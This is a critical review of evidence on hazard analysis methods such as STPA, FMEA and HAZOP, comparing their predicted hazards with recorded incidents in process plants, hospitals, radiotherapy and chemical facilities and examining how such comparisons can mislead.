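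Finding 49 flaws per accident is not strong support for STAMP, because the number depends heavily on the method. For the Sewol ferry disaster, the CAST analysis lists 52 flaws, while two AcciMaps list 29 and 28 factors. The count also has no baseline, because the review excluded analyses of ordinary work in which no accident had occurred. If an analyst could find 49 control flaws on a ferry that arrived safely, finding 49 on one that sank would explain very little.

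Studies of larger datasets have the same weakness. Puisa and colleagues (2018) applied STAMP's ideas to maritime accidents, Alemzadeh and colleagues to surgical robots, and Banerjee and colleagues (2018) to automated cars. The categories are all types of control problem, so every incident that a coder manages to classify will be counted as a control problem. This work can still be valuable to engineers. If most of the problems with a surgical robot fell under missing feedback to the surgeon, for example, its makers would know where to start.

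Two changes could turn coding into a test. Coders would need to be allowed to record that they found no control flaw worth mentioning, following a rule written in advance for when to do so. They would also need to code a mixture of accidents and uneventful days from the same ships, hospitals or cars, without knowing which was which. If the accident days then showed neither more control flaws nor more serious ones, STAMP's supporters could not easily explain the result away.

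## Do hazard analyses foresee the incidents that are later recorded?

A hazard analysis is easier to test than an accident model because it produces a list that anyone can compare with the incidents that follow. For a long time, few people made this comparison. The Finnish safety researcher Jouko Suokas noted in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (1988) that critics often called these analyses incomplete and inaccurate, although hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. He ran some of the early tests himself, on industrial plants. Several later tests come from hospitals, where staff report enough mistakes and near misses for researchers to count.

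### How the test works

The test needs a list of predicted hazards, a set of recorded incidents, and a rule for deciding whether an incident matches a predicted hazard. Coverage is the share of incidents that match.

The share of incidents that a hazard analysis is judged to have foreseen depends heavily on the rule for matching its entries to incidents. Suppose a nurse gives ten times the prescribed dose because the decimal point has rubbed off a label. A loose rule would count the entry "nurse gives wrong dose" as a match, while a strict rule would count only an entry that mentions unreadable labels. Under a loose rule, a team that wrote the single line "patient receives the wrong treatment" could score close to 100% without telling the hospital anything useful.

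The result also depends on what researchers count. They can count ten reports of the same mistake as ten incidents or as one type of incident. They can also break each incident into its contributing causes and count how many of those the analysis had listed. This is a stricter test, because the analysts may have foreseen a rubbed-off label but not the staff shortage that left nobody to check the dose.

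Ideally the team finishes its list before the incidents happen. Most researchers use incidents already on file because this is quicker, but then the people who write the list may remember some of those incidents.

### Finnish process plants

In his doctoral dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas (1985) evaluated HAZOP and work safety analysis. In work safety analysis, analysts go through a job step by step looking for ways a worker could get hurt. Suokas compared the analysts' findings with the results of other methods and with actual accidents. The analyses produced a lot of information useful for preventing accidents but had obvious gaps. He judged how much the gaps mattered by the number of accidents and the resulting days of absence. He attributed the gaps partly to both methods' search, which he called heuristic rather than algorithmic. The methods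 prompt people to think of hazards but don't take them through every possibility in a fixed order.

Suokas and Pyy (1988) quantified such gaps in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from the FACTS databank. They considered HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which examines what happens if an operator skips a step or does it wrongly) and MORT (the management oversight and risk tree, which works like a long checklist of ways that safeguards and management can be inadequate). For each incident, evaluators decided which contributing causes these methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant.

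Overall, the evaluators expected the methods to identify 55% of the causes. The figure was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes, and 33% for management and information causes. The hardest to identify were maintenance errors, design errors, and cases where someone misjudged the state of the process.

These figures come from evaluators who read what had gone wrong and then judged whether the methods would have caught it, not from finished analyses. Someone who already knows that a fitter left a valve closed will easily believe that a HAZOP team would have asked about the valve. The 55% is therefore probably too high for real teams with limited time, although evaluators with a low opinion of a method could underestimate what it would catch.

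The differences between the three groups of causes are more informative than the overall figure, since hindsight should have affected all three. Suokas and Pyy add that the methods would mostly have covered management causes in general terms, without the details that mattered in the incident. An entry such as "inadequate training" gives a plant manager little idea of what to change. Supporters of STPA could cite the 33% as a reason for a method that covers management causes more thoroughly, but it isn't evidence that STPA would do better.

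### Antibiotics in two English hospitals

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, assessed analyses that real teams had completed. In 2009, one team at each of two English teaching hospitals carried out an FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then retrieved 52 incident reports about these drugs from the previous three years. They excluded those outside the scope of the FMEAs, such as incidents with children or dialysis patients, which left 22.

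Thirteen of the 22 incidents were of a type the teams had listed, a coverage of 59%. Seven of the nine that the teams had not foreseen were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the database. In the other two, a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route.

A sample of 22 says little about how such teams perform in general. One common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of 100 such samples would produce one containing the true value. For a proportion p from n incidents, Wilson's formula for the interval is:

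(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 13/22 and n = 22, this comes to 0.58 ± 0.19, so the true coverage could be anywhere from 39% to 77%.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 22 incidents as independent, but seven of them involved the same mistake. If the teams had added one line, "dose not given", coverage would have been 20 of 22, or 91%.

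Shebl and colleagues also sent the finished analyses to 56 other health professionals and asked what was missing. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. Neither gap appears among the nine misses, so comparing an analysis with incident reports can overlook serious hazards that have not led to a report.

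### Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments suit this kind of test because many use FMEA and also log small errors. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) studied lung cancer treatment at a British centre. A team of seven agreed on 36 failure modes, using about 30 hours of staff time in total. The centre had treated 750 lung patients between April 2017 and March 2019, and staff had reported 38 relevant incidents, none of which harmed a patient. The team's list covered 25 of the 38 incidents (66%).

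Six of the 13 misses were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two more, staff did not take a weekly image that was due. In another, nobody told a patient about a change in treatment. The last was a rare software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team mostly discussed actions done wrongly and paid little attention to actions done late or not at all. The omitted doses in the antibiotic study fit this pattern. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest that teams ask what makes sure each step happens. The HAZOP guide word "no" and the "not given" row in STPA prompt a similar question, so this gap may be easy to close.

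The 66% is probably too high. Some entries were broad, such as a single failure mode for any treatment plan that the machine cannot deliver, whatever the reason. The first author also wrote the initial list, ran the process and compared the results with the incidents. The team was analysing a service already running, so its members may have known about some of the incidents.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*. They studied planning for stereotactic body radiotherapy, which delivers high doses to a small target in a few sessions. They listed 63 failure modes and had foreseen 20 (61%) of the 33 near misses in the department's records for this kind of planning.

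Yang and colleagues give a much lower figure, saying that FMEA missed 17% of actual failure modes. They divided the 13 missed failure modes by 76, the total of those 13 and the 63 on the FMEA list. But 43 of the 76 appeared in no incident report, so they may never happen. Adding 100 far-fetched failure modes to the list would have lowered the 17% to 7% without helping the team foresee any more incidents. The relevant figure is 39%, because FMEA missed 13 of the 33 failure modes that appeared in incident reports.

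Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, came closest to testing a prediction. At a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, a team had already listed 23 failure modes for standard radiotherapy when the department introduced a new reporting system in September 2022. Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports. Analysts considered 133 of them relevant and matched 91 of those (68%) to a listed failure mode. The list covered five of the six adverse events, but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses.

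Most of the matches involve one kind of mistake. Before treatment, planners outline the healthy organs on a scan so that the beam can avoid them, and in 68 of the reports an outline was missing, misplaced or wrongly labelled. A team that had listed only this failure mode would have covered 51% of the reports. Without those 68 reports, coverage falls to 23 of 65 (35%) overall and to 3 of 17 for near misses.

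How staff reported incidents may also have affected the result. The screen showed a button for each listed failure mode and one for a new issue. A busy radiographer might press whichever button seemed near enough, which would raise coverage. Kornek and colleagues noticed that people also skipped a long list and chose "new issue" to save time, which would lower it. A safety officer later corrected reports in the wrong category. Two of the researchers have a patent pending on part of the software.

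Twelve of the 23 failure modes never appeared in a report. Kornek and colleagues suggest that these failures may be rare, that the safeguards against them may work, or that staff did not report them. If the safeguards worked, coverage understates the value of the analysis, because a failure that a team foresees and prevents leaves no incident to match.

Teams may miss serious failures as well as minor ones. Yang and colleagues report that the 13 failures missed in their test were significantly less severe than those on the list and fell in the lower half of the risk ranking. But an earlier conference abstract on the same test, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), places them in the middle half and says that three were rated severe or critical in the department's records. In Erlangen, the 16 failure modes that analysts added after reading the reports had risk scores similar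 to those of the original 23. The Erlangen analysts had set aside many minor reports beforehand, which may explain the difference from Yang's result.

Newer treatments have too few recorded incidents for a useful test. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 FMEAs, containing 300 failure modes, of a technique in which staff adjust the treatment plan while the patient lies on the couch. Balaji and colleagues searched two incident databases and found only two relevant reports, both already covered by the FMEAs. Coverage was therefore 100%, but with only two reports the 95% interval runs from 34% to 100%.

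### Deciding when two hazards are the same

All these figures depend on someone judging that an incident and an entry on a list describe the same thing. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, measured how well two people agreed on similar judgements, though they compared two lists of hazards rather than a list with incidents. The team held two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used SWIFT (structured what-if technique), where a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step of the work. The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both had the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks.

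The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours and the HFMEA group listed 72 in six. Two researchers then went through the lists separately and marked the risks that appeared on both. Their agreement in the first round, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two people who agree on 75% of their decisions, when guessing would have produced 52% agreement, have a kappa of (0.75 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.48. People usually call this moderate agreement, but it is not very reassuring because both researchers had the same lists and knew the service.

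Many of the difficult cases were partial matches. In one, the first group had listed staff being unaware of a patient's transport needs, and the other had listed staff being unaware of special requirements in general. Potts and colleagues added a category for such cases and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match and 11 had a partial one, so the overlap is 28%, or 46% if partial matches are included. For the 72 HFMEA risks, the figures are 22% and 42%. None of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group considered most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list.

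Potts and colleagues also used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks. If each partial match counts as half, the HFMEA group listed 37% of the SWIFT group's risks. If the two groups found risks independently, the HFMEA group's 72 risks should also be about 37% of all risks, which gives a total of 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. The formula that Potts and colleagues used gives 190. The two lists together contain about 110, which leaves about 80 risks that neither group thought of. This estimate is very rough, because obvious risks tend to end up on both lists, which makes the total too low, and because the number of risks depends on how finely people divide them.

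Both lists omitted problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations of critical incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major weakness, but it hardly came up in either workshop. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, even though the clinics take blood samples. The HFMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure.

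Potts and colleagues think the task diagram was partly responsible, because it covered only the steps the service controlled. The same problem would affect any method that starts from a diagram, including STPA if the analysts leave an outside organisation out of the control structure. Nine of the ten participants nevertheless believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. They may have been right about the hazards within the diagram, but their confidence is a poor substitute for comparing the hazards they identified with recorded incidents.

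### Why the figures cannot be pooled

| Study | Analysis | What the researchers counted | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suokas and Pyy | Four methods, as evaluators expected them to perform | Contributing causes in 69 incidents | 55% | – |
| Shebl and colleagues | Two FMEAs, antibiotics | 13 of 22 incident reports | 59% | 39–77% |
| Yang and colleagues | FMEA, radiotherapy planning | 20 of 33 near misses | 61% | 44–75% |
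| Gilmore and Rowbottom | FMEA, lung radiotherapy | 25 of 38 incident reports | 66% | 50–79% |
| Kornek and colleagues | FMEA, standard radiotherapy | 91 of 133 relevant reports | 68% | 60–76% |
| Balaji and colleagues | 11 FMEAs, adaptive radiotherapy | 2 of 2 relevant reports | 100% | 34–100% |

Although most of these figures are close together, they are weak evidence that hazard analyses foresee about two thirds of incidents. Adding up the five hospital studies gives 151 of 228, or 66%, with a narrow confidence interval, but 68 of those 228 reports are about the same kind of mistake with organ outlines in one German department.

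The studies also differ in which incidents they include. Gilmore and Rowbottom counted nine delays and appointment problems as incidents. Excluding them because they don't affect the radiation dose would have raised coverage to 25 of 29, or 86%. Kornek and colleagues excluded more than half of their reports as irrelevant to the FMEA. Suokas and Pyy's 55% is a share of causes, so it could be lower than the others even if the analysts were equally good.

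The antibiotic teams did their FMEAs after the incidents, while the Erlangen team had finished its list before staff submitted the reports. The analysts in a blind test of STPA on a nuclear plant fault were not told about the fault, but the hospital teams worked in the services they were analysing and could draw on what they remembered. Staff also leave many incidents unreported, and the share probably differs between hospitals.

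None of the hospital studies has a baseline either. To judge whether 60% is good, we would need to know what share of the incidents experienced nurses or radiographers could list in an afternoon without a formal method. If they would also foresee 60%, FMEA added little coverage, although the discussion may still have been worthwhile.

In each of the four hospital studies with more than two incidents, competent teams failed to list roughly a third or more of what the records contained, including some very ordinary mistakes. A hospital should therefore not treat a finished FMEA as complete, and it can easily look for gaps by comparing the FMEA with existing incident reports.

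### Can the scores predict which failures will happen?

A list is more useful if managers can also use it to decide which failures to deal with first. Most of these teams multiplied their ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number. Shebl and colleagues object that the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but it need not be twice as bad, so multiplying it by other ranks has no clear meaning. A mild, common failure rated 3, 8 and 8 gets the same score, 192, as a serious, less common one rated 8, 3 and 8.

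In Gilmore and Rowbottom's list, treating the wrong patient was rated 10 for severity but 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, because staff check identities and take images before treatment. Multiplying the three ratings gave a score of 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. Positioning the patient less than 5 mm out of place scored 252 (4 × 9 × 7) and ranked fourth. Gilmore and Rowbottom prefer to keep the three ratings separate and sort by severity first.

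The antibiotic teams' ratings did not agree well with the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. The difference in severity is weaker evidence against the teams' ratings than it seems, because the reporters had seen what happened to the patient and the teams were probably imagining the worst that could happen.

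Shebl and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for likelihood, neither of them significant. A correlation as strong as 0.77 would fail to reach significance only with about seven pairs of scores or fewer, so either the comparison covered very few kinds of failure or one of the reported figures is wrong. The result does not show that the teams' ratings were useless.

Kornek and colleagues used Wald's sequential test, which is recalculated as each report comes in and stops once the evidence clearly favours one of two rates. After ten months, the test showed that the mistakes with organ outlines were happening at least once a month, whereas the experts had rated them as happening several times a year. The hospital improved its procedures and training as a result. The other 22 failure modes on the original list had too few reports to show that the experts' ratings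 were wrong.

### Chemical accidents after a hazard analysis

The hospital incidents in these studies mostly caused little or no harm, but chemical plants provide more serious cases. Since the early 1990s, US regulations have required a hazard analysis for certain processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) uses accidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board to show how such analyses had left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated".

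Coverage measures only whether hazards were detected and listed. An unappreciated hazard may be on the list but have too low a rating or a safeguard that would not work. We cannot estimate how common either problem is from Kaszniak's cases, because he chose them as examples of what goes wrong. A plant whose HAZOP team spotted a hazard and fixed it would not have come to the Board's attention.

In 2025 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published a list of ten common oversights. Some are failures of foresight, such as considering that the pressure in a vessel could get too high but not where the relief valve would discharge the contents. Others come later, such as keeping poor records and failing to follow up on recommendations.

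According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety professionals, the Chemical Safety Board found two failures before a fatal explosion at a plant owned by the company Williams. The company had not properly completed a hazard analysis recommendation to protect the reboiler (a heat exchanger that boils liquid) that later ruptured, and it had done no hazard analysis for the work staff were doing on the day of the explosion. A coverage test could count this accident as foreseen because of the recommendation, even though the recommendation did not prevent it.

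Finding out whether people are safer after an organisation acts on its analysis requires different evidence. Galasso, Ruta and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and Other Prospective Risk Analysis Approaches*, reviewed 14 studies of moving patients within hospitals, 13 of which used some form of FMEA. Four studies reported fewer adverse events after the hospitals made changes. Galasso and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the changes caused the reduction, and call for controlled studies at several hospitals.

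## Does STPA find causes that other methods miss?

The hospital teams that used FMEA failed to list roughly a third or more of the incidents in their records. Supporters of STPA say analysts who switch to it can find causes they would miss with FMEA, fault trees or HAZOP.

Leveson and Thomas make the strongest version of this claim in their handbook. They write that many people have compared STPA with older methods, and that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found, plus many more. The extra scenarios often involved software, or accidents in which nothing failed. Some of the systems had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and "only STPA found the cause of the accident". They also write that STPA took much less time and money. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STAMP and STPA.

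Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 paper. She says very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP exist, and the published ones have weaknesses. She still concludes that experience in aviation, defence and car-making shows that her approach is much more effective for complex systems that rely on software. But she asks for more comparisons, including of costs.

A single counterexample could refute the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find. The claim that it finds more is much harder to refute, because analysts can lengthen almost any list of causes by working on it longer. Finding the hidden cause of a real accident is the most impressive result, because the analysts' list has to match something that happened.

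### Looking for a fault that has already happened

John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, describes a blind test of this kind in slides on digital instrumentation and control (I&C), *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*. The analysts studied the flow control for a nuclear reactor's high-pressure coolant injection system. In an emergency, steam from the reactor drives a turbine, which drives a pump that forces cooling water into the reactor. The steam passes through an admission valve, which opens when the plant needs the pump, and a governor valve, which a computer adjusts to control the turbine's speed. If the turbine spins too fast, a protective trip cuts off the steam and the pump stops.

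Thomas presents the real event as a graph under the heading "No Component Failures", without a written account. The labels suggest that the system's start signal came while the admission valve was closed, but the signal that enabled the computer came only when the valve was 17% open. Steam was apparently reaching the turbine before the computer began to control it, so the turbine sped up towards the trip point. Every part seems to have worked as its designers intended, and the mistake was to enable the computer so late.

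The STPA analysts listed "equipment operated beyond limits" as a hazard. One of their unsafe control actions was that the computer commands the governor valve to open further when the turbine is already running too fast. They gave 14 possible reasons for this command that involve bad feedback, under four headings: an enable signal that comes too early, one that comes too late, a wrong reading of the water flow, and a wrong reading of the governor valve's position. One reason for a late signal is that the switch that detects the admission valve's position is misaligned or set too high. This seems to match the cause of the real incident, although Thomas doesn't mark it as the match.

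If so, the entry is a good match even under a strict rule, because it names the right signal, the right problem with it and a plausible reason. But the value of a correct entry depends on how many other entries there were. The 14 reasons cover only one kind of flaw behind one unsafe command, and Thomas gives no total for the whole system. Finding the fault would be a considerable achievement if the full analysis had 30 scenarios, but if it had 3,000, an engineer reading the list before the event might have had little reason to pick this one out.

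Thomas also doesn't say who did the analysis, who decided that it matched the event, or whether anyone tried another method under the same conditions. The slides therefore support the claim that STPA found the fault, but not that only STPA could have found it.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, was comparing hazard analysis methods for digital equipment at about this time. Its project manager, Ray Torok, described the work to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a public meeting, transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). He said engineers at power companies had found the traditional methods less effective for digital equipment than they would like. The transcript lists Thomas among EPRI's representatives, so at least one of STPA's leading teachers took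 part in the project.

Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, judged a range of methods by six criteria. These included whether a method could rank risks, identify new kinds of digital failure and describe new interactions. STPA and fault trees both did well, but the researchers concluded that no single method, in its current form, could deal with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants. They then combined STPA with fault trees.

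EPRI's conclusion is compatible with the blind test, because STPA could find a fault that other methods miss and still be a poor guide to which faults matter most. The six criteria also concern what a method can do, and a method could satisfy all of them and still miss the late enable signal. But the conclusion does count against reading the handbook as permission to drop the older methods.

### A fire at a fertiliser plant

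Leveson considers a study by Jamal and colleagues (2022) the most scientific comparison. It examined a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant, with both automatic and human controls. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system and produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers had checked the results for gaps. The team missed the need for a seal gas valve to close whenever the methanator, a reactor in the same process, shut down. The missing function later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

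An STPA team then analysed the same system using only information from before the plant opened. Nobody told them about the fire. According to Leveson, only this team anticipated the causes of the fire and the repairs the plant later made. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

This is better evidence than the nuclear slides. The HAZOP was clearly competent, so the usual complaint that STPA was compared with a weak analysis does not apply, and the STPA team's better result did not come from spending more hours. However, the test may not have been fully blind. The STPA team could ask questions about the system, and anyone who knew about the fire might have given unintended hints when answering. Leveson gives the number of HAZOP actions but not the number of STPA recommendations, so we can't compare the lengths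 of the lists. Her reference for the study also appears to list Thomas as an author.

A more serious problem is that the test used an incident whose cause the HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP had failed before the STPA team started. If the HAZOP team had spotted the missing function, the plant would probably have added it, and there would have been no fire to study.

Suppose a plant has 100 design flaws, and HAZOP and STPA would each independently find 80 of them. HAZOP misses 20, and STPA finds 80% of those, or 16. A researcher who tests both methods only on the flaws that caused incidents after the HAZOP will report that STPA finds 80% of them and HAZOP finds none, even though the two methods are equally good. With a single incident, there is an 80% chance that only STPA finds the cause.

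A fairer test would also include incidents from plants whose designers had used STPA, and ask HAZOP teams to look for the causes. HAZOP would have the advantage there for the same reason. The fertiliser study does show that a small STPA team can find a dangerous flaw after a good HAZOP has missed it. This supports using STPA alongside HAZOP on a plant of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence for replacing HAZOP with STPA.

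### Does STPA find everything the other methods find?

Answering this requires several groups to analyse the same system with different methods and compare the causes they list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) did this in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly dividing 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault trees on the third. This design is sensible because an unusually talented group would help all three methods equally.

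The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. They had to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the doors must not open while the train is moving.

| Method | Average share of all the requirements reported | Average share of the types of requirement reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
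| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which normally means the share of the correct answers found. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%. They would add up to more if two groups had written the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. So either no two groups wrote the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a set of train doors, or the total includes duplicates. The column therefore measures which method produced the longest lists, and we can't use it to judge whether the STPA groups found what the others found.

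The second column is more useful because different methods can share a type of requirement. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types such as missing input and wrong output. On average, the STPA lists included 70% of the types that at least one group had reported. This contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the other methods find, at least when beginners use it for two hours. STPA may even have had a slight advantage, since Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took some of the types from Leveson's list of control flaws.

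The STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% more time, so they reported only about 10% more per hour. However, they used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more with a longer limit.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA's lead over FMEA was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but two problems weaken this result. Each group handed in one joint list per system, so the test compares nine lists, not the work of 21 independent people. The shares for each system also add up to 100%, so one method's share can rise only if another's falls. The test assumes that the results don't affect one another.

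Nobody in the experiment was an expert in any of the methods, and the group had little experience of safety analysis, although five students had learned about fault trees or FMEA before. This avoids the mismatch between experts and beginners that Leveson complains about, but the results may not apply to professionals. The experiment also had no recorded incidents to compare the lists with, so a requirement counted in STPA's favour whether or not breaking it had ever caused a train door to injure someone.

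Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used fewer analysts but published their lists in full. They studied a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had analysed it with STPA in an earlier paper. Beer then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at Sulaman's results. They estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

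STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. Eight of the FMEA hazards had no match on the STPA list. In one, which Beer gave the highest possible severity, the manual brake does not take over when the automatic brake hands back control. In another, an attacker impersonates one of the car's sensors. Some STPA hazards also had no match on the FMEA list, including the car braking when there is nothing in front of it.

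The FMEA found software errors, which supporters of STPA say older methods can't do. Five of the eight hazards that only the FMEA found involved software, compared with eight of the 11 that only STPA found. STPA was better at explaining how a hazard could arise. For many of the STPA hazards, Sulaman listed separate causes such as a failed sensor, a lost signal and a late signal, while some of the causes in the FMEA were vague, such as a software failure.

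A defender of STPA could reply that Sulaman's analysis was weak. Beer had 20 years of experience in industry, and Sulaman had five as a researcher. Sulaman and colleagues found no human errors with either method and suggest this may be because the system involves too little human input. But the driver can respond to the warning, ignore it or press the brake pedal during automatic braking. Green and colleagues' analysis of a parking system listed 44 unsafe control actions for the driver alone, so an STPA of automatic braking that finds no human errors looks incomplete.

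The objection is reasonable, but we can't blame the analyst for hazards missed using STPA and blame the method for hazards missed using FMEA.

### What counts as one hazard?

Sulaman and colleagues report 13 hazards found by both STPA and FMEA, nine found only by STPA, and eight found only by FMEA. But their matching table shows 11 found only by STPA. Two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared hazards on the FMEA list correspond to 11 on the STPA list. The difference comes entirely from how finely each analyst divided the same problems.

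The STPA list has three entries for unwanted braking, with the false signal coming from the collision estimate, the brake controller or the brake system. It has three more for an engine that keeps driving the car forward because the computer did not change the transmission, did not limit the fuel and air, or did not switch off the engine. Only the transmission entry has a match in the FMEA.

One could reasonably treat these six entries as two hazards, "the car brakes for no reason" and "the engine does not slow down". The hazards found only by STPA would then fall from 11 to seven, fewer than the eight found only by FMEA, though merging similar FMEA entries might reduce that eight as well. Grouping the entries differently could therefore change which method has the higher count without changing what either method found. Sulaman and colleagues say they want to compare the types of hazard and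 not the numbers, which seems wise.

Combinations of causes make counts even less reliable. Williams and Clark combine STPA with fault trees to analyze a small laboratory system that pumps water through a tank. The tank drains if the pump stops while the valve is open. The ordinary fault tree has seven basic events and 12 cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that drain the tank. Adding the unsafe control actions from STPA raises the number of events about fourfold, to 30, but raises the number of cut sets almost 15-fold, to 176.

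The number grows so fast because most cut sets combine one pump event with one valve event. If there are 3 ways for the pump to stop and 4 ways for the valve to open, there are 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. With 11 and 16 ways, there are 11 × 16 = 176. An engineer could accurately report 164 new accident scenarios, but most of them would be new pairings of a much smaller number of problems.

Williams and Clark report 96 cut sets that consist only of unsafe commands from digital components in their table, but 120 in their discussion. Either way, 18 of these cut sets involve only one digital component. This is the more useful finding, because that component could drain the tank by itself, whereas the ordinary fault tree always needed two failures. The engineers would have learned this important fact about their system from even one such cut set.

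### Would any second analysis find something new?

Much of the case for STPA comes from analysts who applied it to systems that others had already analysed. Sulaman and colleagues describe several such studies. In one, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. In another, Ishimatsu and colleagues studied a cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station, and reported that STPA found everything in the existing fault trees plus additional causes in the software and system design. Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who made such comparisons had presented STPA or helped develop it.

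The 19 requirements may still be correct. A method's developers tend to be the best at using it, so their results may show what skilled analysts can achieve with STPA. But the developers also decide which entries count as new and important, and they have a reason to hope for many.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from STPA and how much from having a second team. In the two London workshops that Potts and colleagues compared, the SWIFT group found 33 risks that did not even partially match any on the HFMEA group's longer list. The HFMEA group also found many risks that the SWIFT group missed, but if the SWIFT workshop had been presented as a review of the HFMEA, it would have looked very successful.

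One way to test this is to give a finished analysis to two new teams of equal skill, one using STPA and the other repeating the older method. If both teams find 20 new causes, the benefit comes from looking again. If the STPA team finds 20 and the other finds five, and independent engineers agree that the causes are real, STPA accounts for most of the difference.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports a similar success without such a comparison. The project introduced 59 NRC staff to STPA in seminars and workshops. Thomas writes that they used it to find real flaws in control system designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is encouraging, since many of them were new to STPA. But an expert guided them, and they might have found some of the flaws with an equally expert HAZOP leader.

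The NRC staff were more cautious in the part of the report they wrote themselves. They noted that the result depends on the analysts' competence, and that the NRC had no criteria for judging it. A company could therefore submit a long STPA as evidence of safety, and the staff might not be able to tell whether the analysis was any good.

### A more formal search for scenarios

Thomas has also tried to make STPA less dependent on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) quotes a complaint that finding unsafe control actions works well but the search for loss scenarios "feels ad-hoc". In response, he sorts the scenarios into four classes before looking for detailed causes. The invented examples below illustrate the four classes for the unsafe action "the computer commands Park while the car is moving".

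| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe decision | The computer receives correct information but still gives the command | A software rule commands Park whenever the door opens, even if the reported speed is above zero |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | The computer gives the command because its information is wrong or misleading | The wheels lock on ice, so the sensors report zero speed |
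| 3. Unsafe path for the command | The computer does not give the command, but the transmission receives one | A Park command from the previous stop arrives late |
| 4. Unsafe process | The transmission receives no command but behaves as if it had | A worn part drops into the locking position |

The classes are complete in a limited sense. If the computer gives the command, its information is either adequate (class 1) or inadequate (class 2). If it doesn't, the transmission either receives a command anyway (class 3) or locks without one (class 4). An analyst who has nothing under class 3 knows there is a gap to look into.

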